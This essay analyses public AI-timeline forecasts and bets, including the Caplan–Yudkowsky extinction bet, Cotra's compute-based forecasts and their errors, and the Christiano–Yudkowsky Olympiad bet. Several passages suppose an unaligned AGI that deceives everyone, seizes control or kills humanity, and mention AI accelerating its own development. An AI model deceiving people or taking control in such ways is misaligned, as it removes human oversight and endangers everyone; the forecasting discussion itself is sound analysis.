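Other commenters raised more problems with inferring a belief from the price. One thought the biggest uncertainty was whether both men would remember the bet and bother to settle it. If Caplan had expected a 10 percent chance of not being repaid, his expected return would have fallen from 5.5 percent a year to about 4.6. (Under the terms, if Yudkowsky dies, the debt passes to his main heir, provided the heir has inherited more than $200 from him.) Another pointed out that Yudkowsky plainly wanted to lose, which makes it harder to infer anything from his willingness to bet. A third complained that the sums were too small, relative to income, to show that anybody was sincere.

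Colbourn's bet, which Caplan (2026) announced on April 21, has much steeper terms than Yudkowsky's. The money doubles in under four years, a return of about 21 percent a year above inflation. With 3 percent interest, the bet breaks even at about a 44 percent chance of doom, compared with 27 percent for Yudkowsky's. Caplan considered it a much better deal for himself, but he thought pessimists should find his defeat more foreseeable in 2026 than in 2017 because AI had advanced faster than most people expected.

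### How Caplan can win after AGI arrives

Yudkowsky wrote the terms himself, and they are generous to Caplan. If any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface when the deadline arrives, Caplan wins outright. That covers several very different futures:

- Nobody has built AGI.
- Somebody has built it, and it is safe.
- Somebody has built an unaligned AGI that hasn't yet killed everyone, or that has taken control of the world but left some people alive.

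Caplan also wins if someone who controls an AGI deliberately uses it to end the world, but Yudkowsky wins if someone simply builds one, releases it, and it kills everyone. They agreed to ignore the possibility that an AGI is deceiving everyone, so the world counts as not ended if people still seem to be walking around on Earth and nobody definitely knows that anything like an AGI has acted.

Yudkowsky wins only if AGI arrives before 2030, is deadly, and kills everyone before the deadline. The bet therefore separates pessimists with short timelines from everyone else, and is weak evidence about any one of these conditions. Someone who is certain that AGI would kill everyone at once, but gives it only a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2030, is as pessimistic about alignment as anyone can be. Yet their probability of doom by 2030 is 25 percent, below the 27 percent break-even point, so on that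 calculation they should take Caplan's side. So should a moderate who puts the conditional risk at 20 percent, however soon they expect AGI.

The 2017 bet does reasonably well on some of the four tests. The two men's odds clearly differed, and paying in advance gives the pessimist money to spend. But a win for Caplan would be weak evidence about risk. If Yudkowsky's probability was 27 percent and Caplan's was close to zero, survival to 2030 would provide less than half a bit of evidence in Caplan's favor. If AGI has arrived by then and people are fine, Caplan collects even though he doubted that AI would do much. The $10 bet from 2008 would be far more informative in that case, provided the AI was superintelligent and its makers had ignored alignment.

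Caplan has also made a bet that leaves out risk almost entirely. He writes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky suspects AI will dramatically change the world economy but is undecided about whether the changes will be good or bad. Caplan expects AI to be more like electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if Caplan finds it plausible that the economy met one of several conditions for dramatic change in at least one year by the end of 2044. A pessimist and a moderate could both take Karnofsky's side, though the pessimist would worry about not surviving to collect the money. The bet is a fairly clean test of whether AI will matter soon, but for the same reason it doesn't test whether AI will be safe.

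### Children, teeth and jobs

Yudkowsky's most quoted remark about dates comes from a Twitter post on December 2, 2022, two days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wrote that he was "pouring some cold water on the latest wave of AI hype". He guessed that scaling up ChatGPT would not be enough to produce AGI, and that AGI would take surprisingly long to arrive. He added that parents conceiving a child that day "may have a fair chance of their child living to see kindergarten".

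A child conceived in December 2022 would be born around September 2023 and start kindergarten in the United States in the autumn of 2028 or 2029. So Yudkowsky considered it a pleasant surprise if humanity had a fair chance of lasting about six more years. Without the first half of the tweet, the remark looks like a prediction of imminent doom. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* compares him to Paul Ehrlich, who wrongly predicted in 1968 that overpopulation would cause mass famine, and says Yudkowsky declared that such children have "only" a fair chance, though he didn't write "only". The comparison has some basis, since a fair chance of reaching kindergarten is a terrible prognosis for a healthy child, but that version omits that he was arguing against people who expected AGI even sooner.

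In March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that a six-month pause on training the largest models was too little. He described his partner's grief at watching a daughter lose her first tooth and thinking that she would not get a chance to grow up. Children usually lose their first tooth at about six, so she would have turned eighteen in about 2035, but the passage conveys dread and doesn't give a probability. The article's central claim, that everyone will die if people build a sufficiently powerful AI, has no date. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that spring, Yudkowsky measured the remaining time in model generations. He thought a halt starting from a GPT-5-level system might leave much less room before the dangerous range than an earlier one.

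Another tweet, from December 2023, suggests later dates. Yudkowsky asked when the last person was born who would grow up to be employable at intellectual work, and suggested 2016 or 2020. Those children turn eighteen in 2034 and 2038. Taken literally, the question implies that AI will replace human intellectual workers in the mid-to-late 2030s, and that people will still be alive then. He may have been setting extinction aside for the sake of the question, but the tweet alone gives no sign that he expected everyone to be dead by 2030.

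Yudkowsky came closest to an ordinary forecast in a Guardian interview published in February 2024. When pressed for probabilities, he said that humanity's remaining time looked to him more like five years than fifty, and that it could be two years or ten. Counted from the interview, that means roughly 2029, with 2026 and 2034 also possible. He gave two and ten years as examples, not as the ends of an interval, so his answer still can't be scored as a probability distribution.

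After that he went back to discussing the outcome rather than the date. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a conditional claim in its title and argues that the outcome of building superintelligence is easier to predict than when it will be built. In a later press interview carried by DT Next, Yudkowsky said that the events of the past 25 years had not invalidated the underlying theories. He was defending the conditional claim, which doesn't depend on whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2060.

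### Markets that cannot pay

Yudkowsky has also traded on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet with a play currency called mana. According to one commenter, he bought "yes" shares at up to 40 percent on whether AI would wipe out humanity by 2030. On an ordinary question, someone who buys "yes" at 40 percent thinks the chance is at least that high, because a "yes" share pays its full value if the event happens.

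On this question, nobody would be alive to be paid for a correct bet on doom, and nothing can fix that. A buyer of doom shares can profit only by selling them at a higher price before the end. Anyone who bets on survival must tie up mana for years to earn a small return, though Manifold at one time eased this problem by offering interest-free loans against bets. The LessWrong user scrooge mcduck concludes in *scrooge mcduck's shortform* that such markets trade more like opinion polls, and a reader of Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* called them polls weighted by mana.

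The 40 percent is therefore best read as a poll answer. It deserves some weight, since Yudkowsky chose to give it and spent a little mana doing so, but less than a bet in which he stood to lose something he valued.

Kendiukhov set up some markets on Yudkowsky's future statements, which can resolve while people are still alive to collect. One is on whether he will ever claim to be more than 50 percent sure that AI will kill everyone within a year of the claim. It would show when he thinks extinction is close, but only once he states a probability.

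### A median of 2029

In 2025, after Yudkowsky had referred to the funder's "doctrine" of AGI in 2050, a commenter on LessWrong estimated Yudkowsky's own timeline from four of his public signals: the "well before 2050" of the 2021 essay, the kindergarten tweet, the TIME article and the Manifold trades. The commenter arrived at a median of 2029, with very wide uncertainty on both sides, and asked whether Yudkowsky would call that his own doctrine of AGI in 2029.

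The commenter was mainly objecting to the word "doctrine" and called the figure just an estimate from outward behaviour. The evidence for it, with some that the commenter did not use, looks like this:

| When | What he said or did | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2017 | Bet with Caplan | Some chance of extinction before 2030 |
| December 2022 | Kindergarten tweet | A "fair chance" of surviving until 2028 or 2029 |
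| March 2023 | TIME article | Extinction before about 2035 |
| December 2023 | Tweet about employable children | AI replaces intellectual workers in about 2034 to 2038 |
| February 2024 | Guardian interview | Extinction in about 2029, perhaps 2026 or 2034 |
| By 2025 | Manifold trades | Up to 40 percent on extinction by 2030 |

Only the Guardian interview points to 2029. A "fair chance" could mean 30 percent or 70, and "may have" weakens it further. The Manifold price, if it was his actual probability, implies a median after 2030. The price may instead have been a minimum, which would be compatible with 2029 but wouldn't favour it. Most of these remarks are also about extinction, not AGI. Someone who expects extinction to follow AGI quickly and almost certainly would put the two dates close together, but that expectation is an extra assumption.

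On another LessWrong thread later that year, a different commenter treated the "fair chance" as a median and got late 2028 for AI killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that a person can do better by admitting ignorance than by saying a lot of wrong things, and summarised his answer to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false". He had added that her timelines were too long only because people insisted that he say which way her estimate was wrong. When another reader asked why he had added that, he said there was some justice in the demand.

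The commenter was not satisfied, and pointed out that Yudkowsky had taken the 2030 bet and written the tweet. The commenter added that he had attacked the 2050 forecasts at length but had hardly ever criticised forecasts that were much too early, and that he kept calling people who had believed in 2050 fools. The commenter argued that this would be very unfair if AGI arrived after 2037, so Yudkowsky must be confident that it will come sooner.

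Yudkowsky answered the point about early forecasts with the example of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. He said he had disliked the title because he thought it would damage credibility once 2027 came, but he hadn't complained because he didn't expect that to work. One of its authors replied that they had interviewed him early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had asked. Yudkowsky also said he had long been telling people to stop trading timelines "as if they were astrological signs".

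His silence about early forecasts is therefore poor evidence that he agreed with them. His defence also works for the 2021 essay, since a critic can show that a method is bad without offering a better date. It works less well for his other statements, because he chose to mention kindergarten, and "more like five years than fifty" is more specific than "I don't know". Someone can be very unsure when AGI will arrive and still have a median estimate.

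The year 2029 is too precise to attribute to him. The record does support saying that, from 2022 to 2024, he gave extinction by about 2030 a substantial chance, probably tens of percent, and would have been surprised if humanity lasted until 2050. That is enough for a bet with most moderates on whether everyone will be dead by 2030, but it might not be enough for one on when AGI will arrive. Anthropic, which builds these systems in the belief that it can make them safe, publicly expected AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a data center" by early 2027, earlier than any date on Yudkowsky's list except the "two years" he mentioned to the Guardian.

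## How the 2020 and 2021 forecasts have held up

Cotra's 2020 report gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2050, and few people who follow the field still expect it to take that long. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) puts current forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s, with the later dates coming mostly from people who think present methods will fail. Alexander, who had reviewed the report in 2022, asks why a model with such good premises gave a date about twenty years too late.

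### The input that was wrong

Alexander relied on John Crox, who in 2025 compared the model's inputs with data from the research group Epoch AI. Crox was mainly checking a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, who had added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. Both models depend on effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year. In Epoch's data it grew 10.7-fold. Companies used 3.6 times as much computing power each year, and better algorithms made that power go 3.0 times as far. (The forecast for the total happens to equal the measurement for computing power alone.)

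The two forecasters were close on spending and chip prices but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. They expected algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year, and the actual rate was 200 percent. At that rate, the compute needed for a given result halves every seven or eight months, rather than the two and a half years their forecast implied.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who took leading image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 and retrained each until it matched AlexNet, a landmark 2012 model. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, which means that the computation required halved every 16 months and efficiency rose about 68 percent a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate, because she thought researchers would make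 faster progress on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks than on something as broad as transformative AI. She added that some readers would want to adjust in the other direction, and they would have been right. Alexander explains that later research found measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and hard ones. Hernandez and Brown had measured progress on an easy task, matching a 2012 image classifier, rather than on the hard task of advancing the frontier of AI.

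Alexander estimates that effective compute must grow by about twelve orders of magnitude. If it grows g-fold a year, that would take roughly 12 / log₁₀(g) years.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date, starting in 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30%, as Cotra assumed | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| 68%, her main source unadjusted | 4.7-fold | 18 | 2038 |
| 200%, with her computing-power forecast | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
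| 200%, with measured computing power | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting the algorithms alone brings the date forward by eight or nine years, compared with less than four years for correcting computing power alone.

Cotra's actual model gives 2052 rather than 2042 because it assumes spending grows more slowly after 2025 and caps the total gain from algorithms. For the genome and medium-horizon anchors, the cap was a factor of about 1,000 by 2100, which a threefold annual gain would reach in just over six years. Davidson's model originally gave a median of 2043, but when Crox put in Epoch's numbers, it gave AGI in 2030.

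Newer measurements make the 30 percent look even worse. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, twice the rate in Crox's comparison. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations. That is less than a quarter of the roughly 4 × 10²⁶ operations that the largest budget of 2025 would have bought on Cotra's assumptions. Kaplan also said that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. If the same is true of other companies' models, outside data like Epoch's may overstate how much of the progress came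 from computing power and understate how much came from algorithms.

AI has also started to contribute to the algorithms. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, November 2026) reports on an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. It ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and thought much of the acceleration came from AI itself. The estimate covers well-specified tasks that are easy to grade, so it may not hold for messier work. AI speeding up its own development is the feedback loop that Davidson added to Cotra's original model.

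It is less clear that algorithms improve at a steady rate regardless of the size of training runs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* emphasises a few large changes, such as the switch in 2017 and 2018 to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage over the older design grows as models get bigger. Some of the measured algorithmic progress may therefore come from larger training runs, and that part would slow if the runs stopped growing.

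### Was the method sound?

Alexander thinks Cotra's approach has held up well. Capabilities have risen fairly predictably with effective compute, and progress has not required the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected to make her calculation irrelevant. Yudkowsky's guess that GPT-style models would level off soon after GPT-3 was also wrong, unless later changes, such as training models to reason at length before they answer, count as a departure from the GPT design.

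Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion training run by 2025 deserves credit too. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that in 2022, with two more years of evidence, a group of superforecasters expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million and the largest of 2030 to cost $100 million.

Progress looks smoother over long periods than over short ones. Alexander counts one change in the trend since the report, in 2024, when developers began letting models compute for longer before answering. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on an index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change in April 2024. Alexander argues that this is too small to matter much over twelve orders of magnitude. That is a fair defence of the method, but a near-doubling of speed matters a lot to anyone betting on a particular year.

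Events have also tested only half of the model, because researchers can measure how fast effective compute grows but won't know how much AGI requires until somebody builds it. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year from the 10²³ FLOP used for GPT-3, it would pass the short-horizon anchor in about 2028, the genome anchor in 2030, the long-horizon anchor in 2035 and the evolution anchor in 2037 or 2038. If it passed all of them and there was still no AGI, that would be much better evidence against the anchors than anything available in 2021.

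For the same reason, the corrected date of 2030 is not yet a success. Alexander notes that it matches current opinion, but Crox made the correction after opinion had moved. Kokotajlo has a better claim to foresight. Around the time Cotra's spreadsheet came out, he changed the inputs to ones he thought more accurate, and he remembers getting a median of about 2030. When he brought this up in 2025, Yudkowsky asked why he didn't admit that the intuition came first, if the same method could produce 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions.

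Yudkowsky's objection seems right about the date but too harsh on the model. If one doubtful input can move the answer by twenty years, the answer is weak evidence for any particular year. However, the model can still help identify which input to measure, which Cotra could have emphasized more. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, criticised the model for treating uncertain quantities, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, as fixed numbers. This made the model overconfident, and it gave less than a 10 percent chance to timelines as short as today's median.

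Yudkowsky did better on the date than on the method. As Alexander reads him, he expected AGI before the 2050s because either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better first. Deep learning seems to be succeeding quickly, the possibility he had taken less seriously. He was also right that accumulating knowledge would keep reducing the compute required, and Cotra's largest error was on this point. But he had said that nobody knew how to measure that knowledge, and Epoch has since measured its effect well enough to correct most of her mistake.

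### Cotra's dates since 2020

Cotra has revised her own forecast several times, usually for a slightly different milestone.

| When | Milestone | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Transformative AI | about 2050 |
| 2022 | Transformative AI | 2040 |
| November 2023 | AI can automate 99 percent of fully remote jobs | about 2036 |
| Early 2025 | Roughly, AI worth a tenfold increase in AI research labour | 2031–32 |
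| October 2025 | AI beats the best human experts at any remote computer task | early 2030s |
| 2026 | AI that could sustain itself and grow without humans | before about 2036 |

The 2023 figure comes from *AI Timelines*, a dialogue in which Kokotajlo expected the same milestone in 4 years and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, expected it in 40. Cotra gave the October 2025 date in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*. The last row is from Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, where she said self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Her opponent, the journalist Timothy B. Lee, had a median of 50 years.

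Cotra said her 2022 revision came mostly from thinking more and talking to people, and less from events in the world. By early 2025 she had stronger evidence from several tests she had funded of whether AI could carry out tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected AI to need two or three years to master them, and it looked likely to do so in half that time. But she had also expected an AI assistant good enough to book her flights and do simple shopping, and she still didn't have one.

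She said at the time that she now deferred heavily on timelines to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Her recent medians are therefore not independent of theirs, and counting both would count some of the same evidence twice.

Cotra's forecasts use different milestones, so it is hard to say exactly how far she has moved. She has written that when someone expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple their median timeline. Another forecaster guessed that switching from the early 2025 milestone to transformative AI would add about two years to his own median. If the same holds for Cotra, her median for transformative AI had reached about 2034, about sixteen years earlier than in 2020.

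In January 2026 Cotra gave a 10 percent chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. By March she had joined METR and, in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026), called her January forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her reaction to her colleagues' investigation of Anthropic that November. She thought the company had apparently already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

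### The charge against Open Philanthropy

On December 20, 2025, Yudkowsky publicly asked whether he had been unfair to Open Philanthropy. He had been telling people privately that the funder, and much of the effective altruism movement around it, had expected AGI to arrive late and had thought disaster unlikely once it did. He believed these views determined where money went and had crowded out saner ones.

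He cited Cotra's median for the dates and, for the risk, Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which estimated about 5 percent. He accused Carlsmith of a "multiple stage fallacy", which means breaking a disaster into steps, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying them to get a reassuringly small number.

Yudkowsky asked for evidence that people who expected AGI in less than thirty years, or who put the odds of ruin above 10 percent, had held real power over funding or publicity before ChatGPT came out. He would not count internal debate or Open Philanthropy's public concession that AGI had a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036. He thought the concession did harm, and compared it to a passenger in an expensive suit on a ship that is already sinking, announcing a 10 percent chance that it will sink within the week.

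Staff replied that Open Philanthropy had directed most of its AI safety funding at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than his thresholds. They thought money could do more good in those scenarios, and many also considered the scenarios likely. One person said they had thought Carlsmith's low estimate silly at the time. Another participant recalled a private talk in 2018 at which people close to the funder took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared outsiders would hear that AI was important but not that it was dangerous.

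Yudkowsky doubted that this amounted to much. He said that grants made "just in case" tend to produce papers that do more harm than good. He also pointed to a contest in which Open Philanthropy invited people to change its views on AI. By his account, Open Philanthropy gave all the prize money to critics who argued for later dates and lower risk, but its own staff afterwards moved towards earlier dates and higher risk.

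The staff's replies reasonably answer the charge about grants, though they are mostly recollections from people with a stake in the dispute. They answer the charge about publicity less well. If senior people privately held short timelines while the funder published a median of 2050, an outsider would have formed the same impression as Yudkowsky.

Karnofsky and Cotra don't seem to have become pessimists as their dates moved closer to the pessimists' dates, though two people are a tiny sample. If late dates had been holding risk estimates down, those estimates should have risen as the dates moved closer, particularly since there would be less time to prepare. In late 2022 Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10 percent or above 90 percent. He evidently also wrote a reply to Yudkowsky's post, saying that the top of his range would now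 be lower, perhaps around 50 percent. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra expected perhaps a year between the automation of AI research and uncontrollable superintelligence. She still thought that using AI to help make AI safe might work, though she saw many ways for it to fail.

### Scoring the forecast

A friend of Cotra's replied that Yudkowsky was overstating how much credit he deserved at her expense. By the friend's account, Cotra had given AGI a 15 percent chance of arriving before 2036, while some people with short timelines might have said 40 percent. Relative to Cotra, they would gain log₂(40/15), or about 1.4 bits, if AGI arrives before 2036 and lose log₂(85/60), or about 0.5 bits, if it doesn't.

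The table does the same for other probabilities, including the 35 percent that Cotra herself gave for 2036 in her 2022 update.

| Chance given to AGI before 2036 | Score against Cotra's 15% if it arrives | Score if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | +0.4 bits | −0.1 bits |
| 35% (Cotra in 2022) | +1.2 bits | −0.4 bits |
| 40% | +1.4 bits | −0.5 bits |
| 60% | +2.0 bits | −1.1 bits |

These scores are sensitive to small changes in the original forecast. Cotra's best guess for 2036 is also given as 18 percent, which would reduce the 1.4 bits to about 1.2. The scores also depend on when in the period a forecaster expected AGI. The friend guessed that Cotra had put about 10 percent on the years from 2025 to 2036. Someone who gave AGI a 40 percent chance before 2036, but put half of that before 2025, would have only 20 percent on the same years and would gain one bit on her if AGI arrived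 in those years.

Cotra will probably lose about one bit to the better forecasters of 2020, which is a real but modest loss. It would concern only dates and have no bearing on the conditional risk.

Yudkowsky can't be given a row in the table because he didn't provide the probability the formula requires. A median "well before 2050" is compatible with any row. Someone with a median of 2045 might give AGI a 20 percent chance before 2036, while someone with a median of 2033 would have to give it more than 50 percent. An admirer could choose the row after the fact, crediting him with two bits if AGI arrives in 2032 but deducting only a tenth of a bit if it hasn't arrived by 2036. The score is meaningful only if the forecaster chooses the row in advance, because a row with a larger possible gain also has a larger possible loss.

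A commenter reconstructed a 2029 median from Yudkowsky's remarks, but Yudkowsky never agreed to it, so it can't be treated as his forecast. He could still name a probability for 2036 today, but he would be betting against Cotra's current estimate, which has risen so much that the two may no longer disagree enough to bet.

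## The Christiano–Yudkowsky bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky did once make a forecast that could be checked. In late 2021, he gave a 16 percent chance, and Christiano an 8 percent chance, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal score, and Christiano accepted that he had lost.

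The Olympiad is a contest in which high-school students write full proofs for six problems over two days. It has no obvious connection to whether AI will kill people. Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on it after a long search for a bet closer to their real dispute.

### The search for a disagreement

The transcript of the September conversation, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), went online that November. In the comments, Christiano offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose. Yudkowsky thought the main obstacle to a bet was that the sudden end of the world he expected and the smooth growth Christiano expected both start out as business as usual, so both men would predict the next few years by extending current trends.

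Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a bet on machine translation, romantic chatbots or self-driving cars. Christiano guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and would grow closer to twofold than tenfold annually. Yudkowsky said his model allowed for large jumps in adoption, but he didn't say how likely they were, so there was no forecast to score.

Earlier that month Yudkowsky and Christiano had argued about EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games from only 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. Yudkowsky at first thought it had improved on earlier programs by a factor of ten to a hundred, and he presented it as refuting Christiano's view that progress is usually gradual where many people are working. An outside estimate then put the gain at about fourfold. Christiano replied that the two previous steps had probably been fourfold and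 twofold, so another fourfold gain was unremarkable. DeepMind also published similar results soon afterwards, so outsiders did not seem to have overtaken it.

Yudkowsky conceded "a Bayes point" but gave a good reason not to give it much weight. Even if progress comes in sudden jumps, most weeks don't contain one. Christiano would then gain a little credit nearly all the time, and Yudkowsky would regain a larger amount once every year or two. Anyone judging between them would need a set of predictions covering several years.

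Christiano said his view would be seriously challenged if a big AI application came from a clever insight in a field with few researchers. He expected the research leading to transformative AI to be more crowded than language modelling was in 2021, while Yudkowsky thought it could come from a neglected field. A bet on this would have been much closer to their disagreement than one on a mathematics contest, but they would have had to agree on what counted as "big" and "crowded", and they didn't.

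Yudkowsky also named three outcomes that he thought were likelier in Christiano's world than in his own:

- Ordinary good programmers earn $10 million a year.
- The world economy doubles within some four-year period before the world ends.
- Somebody spends $10 trillion on training a single AI model.

Christiano and Yudkowsky didn't really disagree about at least two of these. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano answered that he never expected many programmers to earn that much, and that he didn't expect a $10 trillion training run until after people had faced the risk from misaligned AI.

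They did disagree about growth. Christiano proposed a bet in which he gave a 25 percent chance to four consecutive years of more than 10 percent annual economic growth before 2045, caused by automation rather than something like recovery from a pandemic. (Four such years would enlarge the economy by at least 46 percent. Doubling it in four years takes about 19 percent a year.) The bet had the same timing problem as the growth bet they discussed in September, and Yudkowsky would have to wait until 2045 for an ordinary win.

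Christiano suggested paying Yudkowsky once the end looked too close to leave time for four years of growth. A jump to 50 percent growth right after a year below 10 percent might trigger the payment. He admitted that this was "kind of unsatisfying" because the conditions were somewhat arbitrary and Yudkowsky would be paid only just before the end. A later deadline would have raised Christiano's probability but made Yudkowsky wait even longer. They also looked for the reverse kind of bet, on something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve in time.

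### Eight percent and sixteen

The Olympiad came up while Christiano and Yudkowsky were discussing theorem-proving programs. Christiano's first reaction was that an AI gold medal was significantly more than five years away. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised at all by shocking headlines about theorem-proving in 2023 and a gold medal in 2024. Christiano gave a 2024 gold about a 1 percent chance, soon raised that to perhaps 2 percent, and then gave less than a 4 percent chance of a gold by the end of 2025.

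A reader pointed out that Metaculus gave 8 percent for 2025. Yudkowsky replied that his own probability was "at least 16%" and that he would have to look into it before saying how much higher it was.

Christiano then went through some recent contests and saw that luck plays a large part in winning gold. Four of the six problems are sometimes enough, and fairly mechanical methods can solve several types of problem. An AI that could enter four times might well get an easy year. He therefore raised his probability of gold to 8 percent and gave 4 percent to the stricter claim that an AI would solve the hardest problem. He defined the hardest problem in advance as problem 6, or as problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arrangement).

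The stake was credit measured in bits, not money. The first row of the table uses the odds from before Christiano looked at the problems, the second uses the final odds, and the third uses one reader's personal estimate of 30 percent.

| Christiano's chance of gold | The other forecaster's chance | Christiano loses if an AI wins gold | Christiano gains if none does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 16% (Yudkowsky) | 2.0 bits | 0.2 bits |
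| 8% | 16% (Yudkowsky) | 1.0 bit | 0.1 bits |
| 8% | 30% (a reader) | 1.9 bits | 0.4 bits |

Christiano halved his eventual loss by looking at old Olympiad problems, without learning anything new about AI. He suggested that Yudkowsky state a higher probability, which would have earned Yudkowsky more credit if an AI won gold and lost him more if none did. After emailing him, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's prediction as exactly 16 percent.

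### What a gold medal was supposed to change

In February 2022 Christiano wrote that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to perhaps 40, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 percent to perhaps 50. A hard takeoff is a very abrupt move from modest AI to overwhelmingly powerful AI. In the essay he and Yudkowsky had been arguing about, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

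With these figures, a bet about mathematics became a bet about timelines. A probability of 25 percent is odds of 1 to 3, and 40 percent is odds of 2 to 3, so a gold medal would double Christiano's odds on transformative AI by 2040. For that to be consistent with his 8 percent, he must have thought gold about twice as likely in a world that gets transformative AI by then (12.8 percent) as in one that doesn't (6.4 percent):

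P(transformative AI by 2040, given gold) = 0.25 × 0.128 / 0.08 = 40%

P(transformative AI by 2040, given no gold) = 0.25 × 0.872 / 0.92 ≈ 24%

Four years without a gold medal should therefore have lowered his estimate by only about one percentage point. The same calculation lowers his estimate for hard takeoff from 30 percent to about 28. Both changes are small because he already expected to win.

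Christiano's reason for the change in dates was that a machine that can do Olympiad mathematics is direct evidence that powerful AI is technologically closer. On takeoff, he thought a gold medal would suggest that progress depends more on social facts and engineering effort than on gradual, smooth scaling. A capability can then arrive suddenly, when somebody makes a serious attempt at it.

The takeoff estimate also connects the bet to risk, because a faster takeoff leaves less time to notice that an AI is misaligned and do something about it. Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent after a hard takeoff and 15 percent after a slow one (both numbers are invented). Raising the probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent would then raise their overall conditional risk from about 26 to 33 percent. Christiano didn't say how his own risk estimate would change, but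 this is probably the closest the two men came to a bet about risk that a moderate could lose to a pessimist.

He also listed what a gold medal would not show. He called the question mostly "a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in. He thought it said little about the following:

- Deep facts about intelligence, because he believed that he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems.
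- Whether to trust trends, because theorem-proving had almost no trend to extrapolate.
- Whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because investment in theorem-proving had been low.
- Whether huge investment in economically important uses of AI will come before any singularity, because theorem-proving wasn't one of those uses.

The last three had been central to the 2021 argument. The list is also hard to reconcile with a 20-point rise in the probability of hard takeoff. Christiano expected transformative AI to come from a crowded field, so a surprise in an uncrowded one should not have changed his estimate so much. He may have been less sure of that expectation than he sounded, or the 50 percent may have been a rough guess.

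### Gold in July 2025

Google DeepMind came close in 2024, when its specialised systems solved four of the six problems and reached the silver-medal standard. People first had to translate the problems into formal mathematical language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while human contestants get four and a half hours for each day's three problems. Under Christiano's rule, problem 3 counted as the hardest that year because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. The systems solved problem 6 but not problem 3. Christiano had already said that a silver would not change his mind, since he had given bronze or silver about a 20 percent chance.

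Just before the 2025 contest, traders on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a Manifold market based on the bet, put the chance at 45 percent. Christiano had posted detailed rules there. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language, but it had to keep to the human time limits and submit a single proof for each problem, with no partial credit. Its developers had to choose their system before seeing the problems, and they couldn't run a hundred systems and report the best. Christiano was willing to let a company grade its own entry if the result looked defensible.

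The deadline was less clear. Christiano meant an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky had originally spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano said he would probably have given 10 percent, rather than 8, if an AI had been allowed to attempt the 2025 problems at any time until December.

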